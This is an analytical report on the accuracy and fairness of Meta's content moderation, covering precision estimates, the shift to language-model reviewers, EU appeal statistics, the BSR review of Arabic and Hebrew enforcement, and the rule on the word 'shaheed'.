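Meta draws a sample of removed posts and has people label each one as violating or not under its policies. Two people may label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. The company then estimates what share of all removals were correct. *Precision*, Meta's description of the method, gives the result as a range with 95% confidence, but Meta publishes its headline figures without ranges, so readers cannot tell whether a change from "more than 90%" to "around 91%" is real.

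Meta does not mention any outside check of the labels in its description. The measure covers most removals, but not all. Meta samples posts in several languages and says it is confident the result is representative worldwide, though it is still expanding coverage.

A representative worldwide precision figure mostly reflects spam, which Meta removes more often than anything else. According to Meta, Facebook takes down hundreds of millions of spam posts each quarter but fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million spam posts with 94% precision and 10 million incitement posts with 60% precision, the combined precision would be 92.9%, even though four in ten incitement removals were mistakes.

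Meta recognises this problem when it counts wrongful removals. It estimates precision separately for each type of violation, multiplies the error rate by the number of removals of that type, and adds up the results. When it has too few samples of one type for a reliable estimate, it uses the precision of the next larger category. That step would hide the failure if Meta's software did unusually badly on a small category.

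Meta calculates precision by type of violation, but its headline figures are one number per platform, with no breakdown by language, country, topic or community. A platform-wide figure of 91% could hide a large disparity. For example, if precision were 70% for the 2% of removals in one language and 91.4% for the rest, the overall figure would still be 91%. Three in ten removals in that language would be mistaken, compared with fewer than one in ten elsewhere on the platform.

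### Language models as reviewers

Meta said in May 2025 that language models were outperforming its human reviewers in some policy areas. It was also using them to take posts that were very likely harmless out of review queues, which should reduce wrongful removals. The "AI-first enforcement" that Meta announced in March 2026 goes much further by having the models make decisions that people used to make.

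The Financial Times reported that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). Software already made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in early 2025. The language models are taking over decisions that people still made, including many of the cases that older software could not settle.

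Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the gain is modest. For example, if human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, the newer systems would remove 990 correctly and 87 wrongly. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to 91.9%.

Meta's claim could be true even if wrongful removals rose, provided the company also counted missed violations as mistakes. If the same reviewers had made 100 wrongful removals and missed 200 violations, they would have made 300 mistakes in all. A system that caught 90 more violations and made 261 mistakes would match Meta's description, but 151 of those mistakes would be wrongful removals. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's full statement, which refers to mistakes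 "when enforcing against violating content". That wording suggests that Meta counted only wrongful removals, but it does not settle the question.

The 13% figure is also an average. Employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. The figure and the employees' account can both be true if the models do better than people on most posts but worse on Swahili slang or Turkish satire. The detailed test results that Meta published in March cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. On sexual solicitation, the new system caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes, but this is weak evidence that a model can recognise a protest slogan.

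heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds further details from the Financial Times. Meta trained the models partly on earlier decisions by people who reviewed appeals, so the models may have inherited those reviewers' misreadings of dialect. Meta tests new models against its most experienced reviewers, which would catch such a mistake only if those reviewers know the dialect better. The company had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one model may not hold for the other, and Meta's statement to The Guardian did not name the model behind the 13% figure.

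Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was rolling out AI moderation too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies. One insider said the models still removed harmless posts or made them harder to find, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. These employees know the systems well, but they may see mainly the cases that go wrong, and some of their colleagues had lost their jobs because of the change.

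Public examples of wrongful bans also do not show that Meta's new language models moderate worse than people. In July 2026 The New York Times asked Meta about five people who had wrongly lost accounts, and Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase coincides with the new systems, but it could also reflect more people reporting takedowns to the group. Meta has blamed automated systems for several errors during the 2026 elections, but has not specifically blamed its language models.

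Meta could settle much of this dispute by publishing its tests. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, written soon after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer false positives but urged Meta to share results for "different cultures and conflict zones".

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

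The Digital Services Act lets users in the European Union appeal a removal directly to the platform, and requires large platforms to report the results. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, when Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU, excluding advertisements and items for sale. Users appealed 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 posts.

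The table shows the results for seven policies. Some appeals concern removals from before January, so the shares are approximate.

| Policy | Posts removed | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4% | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23.0% | 17.3% | 4.0% |
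| Dangerous organisations | 511,211 | 16.8% | 40.8% | 6.9% |
| Adult nudity | 2,884,181 | 13.7% | 55.1% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6% | 27.2% | 1.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| All policies | 23,800,120 | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored 2.5% of the posts it removed under its cybersecurity policy and the same share under its hateful conduct policy. Nearly every appeal succeeded under the cybersecurity policy, but users appealed very few of those removals. Under the hateful conduct policy, only one appeal in nine succeeded. Treating these success rates as error rates would therefore make the cybersecurity removals look eight times as unreliable.

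To get the error rate for all removals, we would also need to know how many of the unappealed removals were wrong:

Error rate = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed + share not appealed × error rate among those

Facebook's error rate for removals in the EU was 3.3% plus 90.5% of the unknown error rate among unappealed removals. If every unappealed removal was correct, the overall error rate was 3.3%. If a tenth of them were wrong, it was 12.4%. To match Meta's worldwide figure of about one mistake in ten removals, 7.4% of the unappealed removals would have to be wrong. In that case, Facebook would have made about 2.4 million wrongful removals in the EU in six months, and appeals would have corrected a third of them.

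Even this calculation assumes that Facebook decided every appeal correctly. Across Facebook and Instagram, appeals by people who had lost a post or an account took a median of 0.9 hours to decide. Fast decisions help users whose appeals succeed, but leave little time to look into an unfamiliar phrase or a local dispute.

For political speech, the notable result is the 40.8% success rate for appeals under the dangerous organisations policy, over three times the rate for hateful conduct. Automation may be part of the reason. Over a quarter of appeals succeeded in the four policies in the table where software made more than 70% of the removals, compared with less than a fifth in the other three, where software made fewer than half. This could be because software makes more obvious mistakes than people, but the policies also differ in subject and in who appeals. For example, hateful users may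 be more inclined to contest justified removals.

Meta also publishes an automation overturn rate, the share of automated removals that it later reversed. This is one of the few company figures broken down by language. For ordinary Facebook posts in early 2025, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English, 15.7% in French and 23.1% in Italian. Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The higher rate in Italian than in English may reflect less accurate software or more frequent appeals.

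The breakdown covers only the EU's 24 official languages, so it omits Arabic, Kurdish and Urdu, which many people in Europe speak. Meta's overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the Facebook rate for any single language. The overall rate can be lower only because it covers different material, so on its own it makes the treatment of ordinary Facebook posts look far better than it is.

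Other platforms also report appeals, but their figures do not allow a ranking. *DSA appeals do they work* pooled the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed an outcome. TikTok, YouTube, Google, Facebook and Instagram accounted for most of the appeals. The platforms define a complaint differently, and Google Search gave no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints. A common template that platforms first used in early 2026 divides the data by type of content, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Country figures may reveal a sudden error during an election, but they do not distinguish a minority from the rest of the country's population.

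The European Commission also keeps a public database in which platforms record individual moderation decisions, including the rule they applied and whether they used automation. Researchers can use it to compare how often platforms invoke a rule, but not to find wrongful removals, because the records do not include the posts.

### Decisions by outside bodies

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified outside bodies that hear users' disputes, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not X. It asks the platform for the disputed post and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. The platform does not have to comply with the decision.

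Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, and users won 88% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But in 7,378 cases the platform had not supplied the post, and the centre usually ruled for the user by default. When it reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

That figure also combines disputes over posts that platforms removed with disputes over posts they left up. The centre reviewed nearly 600 removals and overturned 52% of them, with similar results for Facebook (55%), TikTok (49%) and Instagram (47%). It also reviewed more than 2,100 complaints about posts left up, and sided with the user in 63% of them and in 70% of those about posts reported as hate speech.

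Some of the removals were plain misjudgements. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the finding. The centre overturned 22 of 36 removals (61%) under rules on dangerous organisations and 35 of 77 (45%) under rules on hate speech. Facebook's own appeal results also show a higher rate for dangerous organisations than for hate speech, but with only 36 cases at the centre, the true rate for dangerous organisations could be from about 45% to 75%.

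These disputes are a tiny and unusual sample of removals. Facebook alone removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in six months, while the centre reviewed fewer than 600 removals from all platforms in a year. Platforms as well as users affected the selection, because platforms supplied the post in only about a third of the removal cases. The 52% would understate how often users were right in the remaining cases if platforms tended to send posts they felt able to defend, but it might not if they mostly failed to find old or deleted posts.

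Account suspensions are the least examined. More than 5,000 eligible users asked the centre to review one, but platforms supplied enough material for fewer than 150 decisions. The centre overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that led to the suspension, or sent the user's profile description instead.

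## Evidence from inside Meta on Arabic and Hebrew posts

Meta does not publish separate error figures for Arabic or Hebrew, but it once let an outside organisation study its internal data on both. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians and their supporters complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. That September, the Oversight Board urged Meta to have an independent body examine whether Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts was biased. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which finished its work in April 2022 and published its review that September.

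### BSR's data and findings

BSR interviewed Meta staff and people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere whom the moderation had affected. It also examined internal data on how Meta's software and reviewers had handled Arabic and Hebrew posts from Israel and Palestine, and read individual cases of removed posts and restricted accounts. BSR could tell a removal from a user's own deletion, which researchers who monitor a platform from outside often can't do.

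BSR warned that there was no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed. Nobody had data on how common violations were in Israel or Palestine, as opposed to the Arabic-language market as a whole. BSR therefore used "over-enforcement" and "under-enforcement" to mean only that it had found instances of each. It also judged that Meta's data were not good enough for detailed publication, so the review gives no error rates and shows only which language fared worse on a measure.

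According to BSR, Meta over-removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. It also proactively detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a significantly higher rate than Hebrew posts. Hebrew content had more under-removal, but this finding rests on internal documents and interviews because Meta had no measure of the violations it missed.

Meta wrongly removed some posts and failed to remove others that broke its rules, and both errors affected Israelis as well as Palestinians. Meta wrongly removed posts by Israelis and wrongly restricted their accounts. It also left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. On peak days Meta had up to ten times its usual number of cases, and staff told BSR that it had too few reviewers in either Arabic or Hebrew to handle them.

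### What the per-user comparison can show

The number of harmless posts that an average user loses depends on three things:

Wrongful removals per user = posts per user × share of posts that follow the rules × false positive rate

If the average Arabic speaker posted three times as much as the average Hebrew speaker during the fighting, Arabic speakers would have lost about three times as many harmless posts per user even if Meta treated every post alike. BSR did not publish how much each group posted.

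BSR says it adjusted for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine, but it is also unclear whether it counted all speakers or only account holders. If it counted all speakers, the comparison would also depend on what share of each group used Meta's platforms.

BSR acknowledged that it had no data on whether Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules at different rates. A community that writes more about armed groups will probably have more violations and also more innocent posts that are hard to judge. These hard cases, rather than the violations themselves, could lead reviewers to wrongly remove more of its posts, even if they apply the same standard to everyone.

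The review does not explain how Meta determined which removals were wrong. If Meta counted only the removals it had reversed on appeal, the result would depend partly on who appealed. If it had reviewers check a sample, they may have misread the same dialects that the original reviewers did and counted some wrongful Arabic removals as correct. In that case, the true gap would be larger than the one BSR found.

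Hebrew is also a poor benchmark because Meta moderated it too little, with no Hebrew classifier that could wrongly remove posts. Meta could have narrowed the gap in wrongful removals by introducing one as inaccurate as its Arabic classifier, but that would not have helped Arabic speakers.

The comparison is still useful because, in Meta's data, the average Arabic-speaking user had more harmless posts removed than the average Hebrew-speaking user. To find out why, BSR had to look at how Meta moderated each language.

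### Why Arabic posts fared worse

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. BSR thought Meta detected more Arabic posts largely because of this and because of its policies on terrorist organisations, which incorporate obligations under US law. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence, so it had neither the software nor enough people to find much of the incitement in Hebrew.

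BSR also believed that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, so the classifiers had fewer examples to learn from. Human reviewers labeled the examples, and some lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge them, so the classifiers probably learned those reviewers' mistakes.

Meta may have sent many Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Moroccan Arabic includes French and Berber words, Egyptian Arabic includes some Turkish, and speakers of some dialects cannot understand one another. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so reviewers of Hebrew posts were fluent and usually knew the context.

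BSR presented dialect errors and poor routing as possible causes for Meta to investigate. It did not test the classifiers or have Palestinian reviewers relabel the removed posts. Stronger evidence about routing comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to US regulators and Congress. They date from late 2020, according to ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021), so they describe the system as it was shortly before the May 2021 violence.

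*Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, uses the documents to report that Facebook's contractors employed mostly Moroccan reviewers for posts from across the Arab world. The Casablanca office claimed in a survey that it could handle "every dialect", but an internal document called this false. Another document described reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect as "close to non-existent", although Iraq had the region's highest reported volume of hate speech on Facebook.

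According to the documents, reviewers also flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time, and wrongly flagged one set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time. Facebook found that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed.

The 77% figure could mean that reviewers flagged 77% of the inoffensive posts they saw, which is a false positive rate, or that 77% of the posts they flagged were inoffensive, which is a precision of 23%. In a queue of 500 inoffensive posts and 500 violations, reviewers would wrongly flag 385 posts on the first reading. On the second, they would wrongly flag 308 if they flagged 400 in all. Both results are very poor, but neither means that Facebook removed 77% of harmless Arabic posts, because most posts never reach a reviewer, and those that do have usually already been reported or received a high score.

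The appeals figure is weaker evidence that Arabic speakers fared worse than others, because users choose which removals to appeal. The success rate of about half is higher than the roughly 35% for Facebook appeals in the European Union in early 2025, but the two figures come from different years and cover different mixes of policies.

Facebook's staff nevertheless considered the problem serious. "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic," one wrote, adding that this limited people's political speech. Facebook told the Associated Press that over the previous two years it had hired more staff who knew local dialects, but that it still had "more work to do" on Arabic.

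### How strikes extended the damage

BSR also found that wrongful removals had left users with false strikes, which made their accounts harder to find or pushed their later posts lower in other people's feeds. Meta penalized Palestinians it mistook for Hamas supporters more heavily than people it wrongly accused of hate speech.

Meta told users when their accounts had become harder to find, but not when it was showing their posts to fewer people. A journalist could lose readers without knowing that an earlier mistake was the cause. False strikes also remained on the accounts of users who had not appealed.

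A user's posts could suddenly lose views even if Meta had not penalised the user. During the crisis, Meta reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine. On 5 and 6 May, a technical fault also stopped Instagram users around the world from resharing posts in stories.

### How Instagram came to block #AlAqsa

On 7 May 2021 Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, during prayers. People shared videos of the clashes under the hashtag #AlAqsa and its Arabic equivalents, but Instagram hid the hashtags from search results and removed some of the posts.

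BuzzFeed News obtained internal messages about the removals. After an employee complained that Instagram had taken down an infographic about the mosque, colleagues replied that the image referred to "alaqsa", a "designated organization". Instagram restored it. The day after employees reported the problem, a member of Facebook's policy team wrote that the word did not break any rule and that removals based only on the mosque's name were errors.

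BSR later learned that an outsourced Meta worker had mistakenly added #AlAqsa to the hashtag blocklist while working from an updated US Treasury Department list of terms. The list included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed Palestinian group that the United States treats as a terrorist organisation. As a result, Instagram hid a hashtag that people were using mainly for the mosque.

Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's head of policy for the region until 2017, told BuzzFeed News that this was "a lame excuse", because the company employed leading terrorism experts who could tell a mosque from an armed group. He suggested that fear of upsetting Israeli interests, or a large number of user reports, might have played a part. Facebook replied that the cause was human error and that no government had requested the restriction. BSR's account supports Facebook's, although BSR also relied on information from Meta.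 A contractor copying terms from a list might not have consulted the company's experts.

The blocklist caused the mistake. Facebook's policy did not ban the word, and even a reviewer with perfect Arabic could not have prevented a keyword system from hiding it. The mistake could affect Muslims more than others even if everyone at Meta was impartial, because US terrorist lists focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim, and some of these groups take their names from religious places. A careless partial match is therefore more likely to block an Islamic term than a Christian one.

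BSR recommended that contractors get approval from Meta employees before adding any keyword to a blocklist. Meta (2022) replied that it had introduced this check.

After correctly acting against groups run by terrorist organisations, WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, wrongly disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics because of their association with those groups. It restored the accounts once it learned of the error.

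### Intentional and unintentional bias

BSR found no intentional bias, either across Meta or among individual employees. It saw no evidence of racial, ethnic or religious hostility in the teams responsible, or of attempts to benefit or harm a group through the rules. Employees are unlikely to admit hostility in an interview, but BSR also found no evidence of it in the internal material it examined.

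It did find several kinds of unintentional bias, a term it also applied to the unequal effects of rules that exist for legal reasons. Terrorist lists affect Arabic speakers more. Palestinians in Gaza also live under Hamas, a listed group, and Meta's policy had no exception for praising such a group's work as a government. A Gazan could therefore break the rules by praising the government for repairing a road, which an Israeli was allowed to do.

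BSR said only that differences between the two moderation systems may have caused further unintentional bias, because it could not rule out different violation rates. Civil society groups also told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off its list. BSR warned that leaving out known Israeli groups could be discriminatory, though it did not think the list needed equal numbers of Israelis and Palestinians.

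Meta said in its reply that publishing BSR's review did not mean it agreed with the findings or methods, but it committed to carrying out ten of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part.

### Lower thresholds for Palestinian comments

Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its software estimated at least an 80% chance that the comment broke the rules. After Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. The Wall Street Journal reported the change on 21 October, and US Senator Elizabeth Warren set out the figures in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December.

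The effect on harmless comments can be large even if the software's scores are accurate. Suppose the software scores 1,000 comments at 90%, another 1,000 at 60% and another 1,000 at 30%, and each score is the true chance that the comment breaks the rules.

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
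| 25% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold to 25% hides 12 times as many harmless comments in this example. If the classifier also overestimates the danger of Palestinian Arabic, as BSR feared, the share of hidden comments that are harmless would be even higher.

The thresholds also imply different judgements about harm. Under the formula that Facebook's fairness team published in 2021, an 80% threshold makes sense if wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a violation, while a 25% threshold makes sense if missing a violation is three times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment. Meta could defend the change by arguing that incitement is more dangerous during a war, but the change also led it to wrongly hide more comments by Palestinian users.

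BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* draws on leaked internal documents about a change that toughened Instagram's moderation of Palestinians' comments within a week of the attack. An engineer had warned internally that the change could bias moderation against Palestinians. Meta acknowledged the change and called it a response to a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories. The company said it had since reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

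A rise in hateful comments relative to harmless ones can justify a lower threshold, because it makes a given comment more likely to break the rules. But for a comment's chance of breaking the rules to go from 25% to 80%, hateful comments would have to become 12 times as common relative to harmless ones, assuming that the classifier recognises both as well as before. Meta has not published the size of the rise, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the change it justified.

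The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that the lower thresholds Meta described to the Board applied to Israel as well as Gaza, in all languages. These thresholds were for automatic removal, whereas The Wall Street Journal's figures are for hidden comments, so both accounts could be accurate.

Lowering classifier thresholds for all languages can still affect them unequally, because it has no effect on comments that a classifier never scores. Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier by September 2022 but was not using it on Instagram comments in October 2023 because it lacked enough data, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by The Intercept (2023).

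The threshold change is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than BSR's per-user comparison. If two comments both scored 30%, Instagram would hide the one from Gaza and leave up the one from London. That difference can't be due to how often people posted or broke the rules. BSR defined intentional bias as deliberately treating some people differently, and a special threshold for one territory fits that definition. But there is no evidence that Meta acted out of hostility to Palestinians, and Meta said it made the change because of the content of the comments.

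Meta moderated more strictly during the war, but it withheld strikes when software removed a video for matching one that specialist staff had already judged to break the rules. The Oversight Board supported this because people were sharing some of the videos to condemn the attack. The exemption did not cover every automated removal, and other users still could not see comments that were wrongly hidden.

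The BBC also compared reactions, comments and shares on news organisations' Facebook pages in the year before and the year after the attack. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets, but rose by 37% for 20 Israeli outlets and by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. The last figure makes it unlikely that a general problem with Arabic caused the Palestinian outlets' decline. But engagement can fall without posts being removed. Meta said pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and Palestinian outlets' local readers may have had more trouble getting online.

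### What Meta has changed

The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta’s bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024) summarises disclosures from a former Meta employee and leaked documents, which The Guardian first reported. Meta used human experts to track the precision of its moderation in many languages, including Arabic. It considered this "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions because it had no translation, and the former employee said that Meta checked Hebrew only on an ad hoc basis. Two years after BSR's review, Meta therefore still lacked comparable error data for the two languages.

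The employee also said that staff had wrongly added images to Meta's matching banks after the October attack and had no process for taking them out. Meta disputed this, saying that removing an image added by mistake was "relatively easy". The documents indicated that Meta had no process at the time for removing groups of images that a later policy decision had made acceptable.

In its final update on BSR's 21 recommendations, published in December 2025, Meta counted 16 as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as needing no further action (Meta, 2025). The total of 16 overstates what changed after the review, because it includes four recommendations that Meta says it was already carrying out, and because Meta's definition of "complete" also covers partial implementation.

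Meta's main change for Arabic speakers is a system, in use since November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to moderators likely to understand it. Meta had concluded from an internal assessment that this would make its moderation of high-severity Arabic content more precise. It expects fewer errors and a better response to sudden increases in violations.

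The update contains no accuracy figures from before or after the change, so the effect is unknown. Meta could measure it by having fluent speakers of each dialect relabel removed posts from both periods.

Meta also dropped BSR's recommendation to tell users who receive a strike exactly how their post broke the rules. The company said it already did this in the vast majority of cases and had higher priorities than extending it to the rest. A Palestinian user who knows only that Meta removed a post under its dangerous organisations policy may not know which word to explain in an appeal. Meta decided not to track hate speech by the group it targets, citing limited resources, so it will not have the figures on antisemitic or anti-Arab posts that BSR wanted. The one recommendation still in progress is to publish how many reports governments make about posts that are legal but may break Meta's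 rules.

Dialect routing can help only when a person reviews the post. Language models now handle about half of Meta's review requests, so their accuracy in Palestinian Arabic may matter more than which reviewer receives a post.

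## The ban on "shaheed" and the rules on dangerous organisations

Until 2024, Meta's rules required moderators to delete any post that used the word "shaheed", usually translated into English as "martyr", for someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The rule applied whatever else the post said, so even a moderator who read Palestinian Arabic perfectly had to delete some posts that praised nobody.

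Arabic speakers can use "shaheed" to honour a man who dies while murdering civilians, but also a soldier, the victim of a car accident or a child killed in an air strike. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), it can also mean bearing witness, and some Muslim families use it as a first name or surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings. Many other languages have borrowed the word, and Meta found that journalists in Pakistan use it for listed people whose violent ideology they do not share.

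### How the rule worked

The ban followed from several decisions that Meta had made about its dangerous organisations policy:

1. Meta kept an unpublished list. Its top tier included everyone whom the US government lists as a foreign terrorist organisation, a "specially designated global terrorist" or a drug kingpin, along with hate groups, criminal groups and attackers that Meta had added itself.
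2. Meta banned praise of anyone in that tier and told reviewers that "shaheed" always counted as praise.
3. Meta removed posts that used the word, in any language, for a listed person or an unnamed member of a listed organisation.
4. The policy's usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply.
5. The author received a severe strike, which leads to restrictions and suspension sooner than an ordinary one.

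Calling someone "shaheed" did not break the rules if that person was not on the list. A news outlet could quote another person calling a listed man "shaheed", but could not call him that in its own words.

The Board gave examples of posts that do not celebrate violence but that reviewers following Meta's guidance would have had to remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road named after a listed person, with "shaheed" in its name. In another, a human rights defender describes a government's summary execution of a listed person.

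Users had little chance of learning about the rule. The only public sign of it was an example of banned praise, which called Timothy McVeigh, the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber, a martyr. The Arabic version translated "martyr" as "shaheed". Meta dropped the example in December 2023 but kept enforcing the rule.

### How much speech it removed

Meta (2023) told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. According to a footnote, the company based this on feedback from its policy experts and reviewers and had not run a statistical analysis. It had better evidence that, among posts reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022, the word was the largest single category of removals under the dangerous organisations policy.

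Neither statement gives the number of harmless posts Meta removed, but the company accepted that it was removing speech that "does not contribute to a risk of harm", particularly from Arabic speakers. The Oversight Board later wrote that millions of users had unfairly lost posts under the rule, but gave no source for that figure.

Meta checks removals only against its own policies, so its error figures would not have shown the problem and could have made a better rule look worse. Suppose reviewers removed 1,000 posts that called a listed person "shaheed", of which 400 celebrated violence and 600 reported a death or mentioned a street. Measured precision would be 100%, because all 1,000 posts broke the rule. If Meta then relaxed the rule but a few reviewers kept deleting harmless posts out of habit, measured precision would fall even though far fewer people were losing posts.

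According to the Board, the rule also discouraged reviewers from considering context, so they mistakenly removed posts about people who were not on the list. For example, Meta allowed users to mourn a relative as "shaheed" and condemn the terrorists responsible by name, but reviewers or software could easily remove such a post by mistake because it contained both the word and a listed name.

### The three options and the Board's choice

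Meta had doubts about the rule long before changing it. In 2020 the company consulted 44 outside experts and organisations and developed two alternatives, but chose neither. In February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board to advise on three options.

The first option was to keep the ban. Meta considered this the easiest to apply because nobody had to work out what a user meant, but acknowledged that it removed the most speech and might treat Arabic speakers unfairly.

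Under the second option, users could call a listed person "shaheed" only in a permitted context, such as news reporting, academic debate or condemnation. The post also could not contain other praise or any "signal of violence". Meta proposed six signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one, military language, a reference to arson or looting, a reference to a known violent incident, and a call for violence against people.

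The third option dropped the requirement for a permitted context. Meta would remove a post only if it contained other praise or support, or one of the six signals. Meta expected this to be easier to apply than the second option, which would require reviewers to recognise a long list of permitted contexts.

The Board recommended a version of the third option with only three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one or advocacy of doing so, and a reference to an attack that Meta has designated under the policy. It left out military language and references to looting because it considered them too broad, and calls for violence because Meta already banned them under another rule. The Board also wanted the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply even when a signal was present, since news reports about a dead militant often show him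 armed.

The table applies each rule to posts that call a listed person "shaheed".

| Post | Ban | Second option | Third option | Board's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report without weapons | Removed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| News report with a photo of him holding a rifle | Removed | Removed | Removed | Allowed |
| Message of mourning without weapons | Removed | Removed | Allowed | Allowed |
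| Message of mourning in military language | Removed | Removed | Removed | Allowed |
| Message of mourning with a photo of him holding a rifle | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Post celebrating his attacks | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Even under the Board's rule, Meta could remove a message of mourning if something other than the word made its purpose unclear.

### The Board's evidence and reasoning

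The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. It delayed publication until 26 March 2024 to study how people used "shaheed" during the war. Researchers reviewed more than 12,000 public posts for the Board and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all uses of the word described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed group or person.

The researchers could see only posts that were still online, so their sample left out any that Meta had already removed for calling a Hamas member "shaheed". The sample therefore cannot show how often people use the word to praise listed people, but it is better evidence of how many innocent posts are at risk when software or a hurried reviewer reacts to the word alone. Meta, which can also see the posts it removes, told the Board that use of the word had not changed during the war.

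Under the human rights standard the Board applied, a restriction on speech must be necessary and no broader than its purpose requires. The Board concluded that the ban failed this test because Meta's other rules already forbade celebrating attacks, supporting listed groups and inciting violence. The ban was especially harmful where listed groups hold power, because journalists there cannot avoid writing about those groups and residents may criticise them in respectful language for their own safety.

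Some organisations, including EFF, also objected to automated removal of posts because they contained the word "shaheed". The Board accepted that Meta needs automation at its scale, but asked the company to publish accuracy figures comparable across languages or regions.

### The case for a strict rule

Violent groups use "shaheed" to honour attackers, as the head of the Combat Antisemitism Movement said in JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’*, and the prospect of that honour may attract recruits. CyberWell's *Shaheed* accepts that many uses of the word are legitimate, but reports posts on Meta's platforms that used it alongside references to Hamas, Hezbollah or the Houthis.

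The Algemeiner's *Language Matters* (2024) warned that without the ban, users could call the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar a "shaheed" after his death. The Board's rule allows this if the post shows no weapon and breaks no other rule. Thousands of such tributes might make a killer seem respectable, even if none called for violence.

Meta told the Board that it had no concrete data connecting such posts to violence. It cited three court cases, but none of them depended on a post calling a listed person "shaheed". In Denmark and the United States, men accused of terrorist offences had written in messages that they wanted to die as a "shaheed". An Israeli court convicted the poet Dareen Tatour of incitement over a poem that urged people to follow "the caravan of martyrs".

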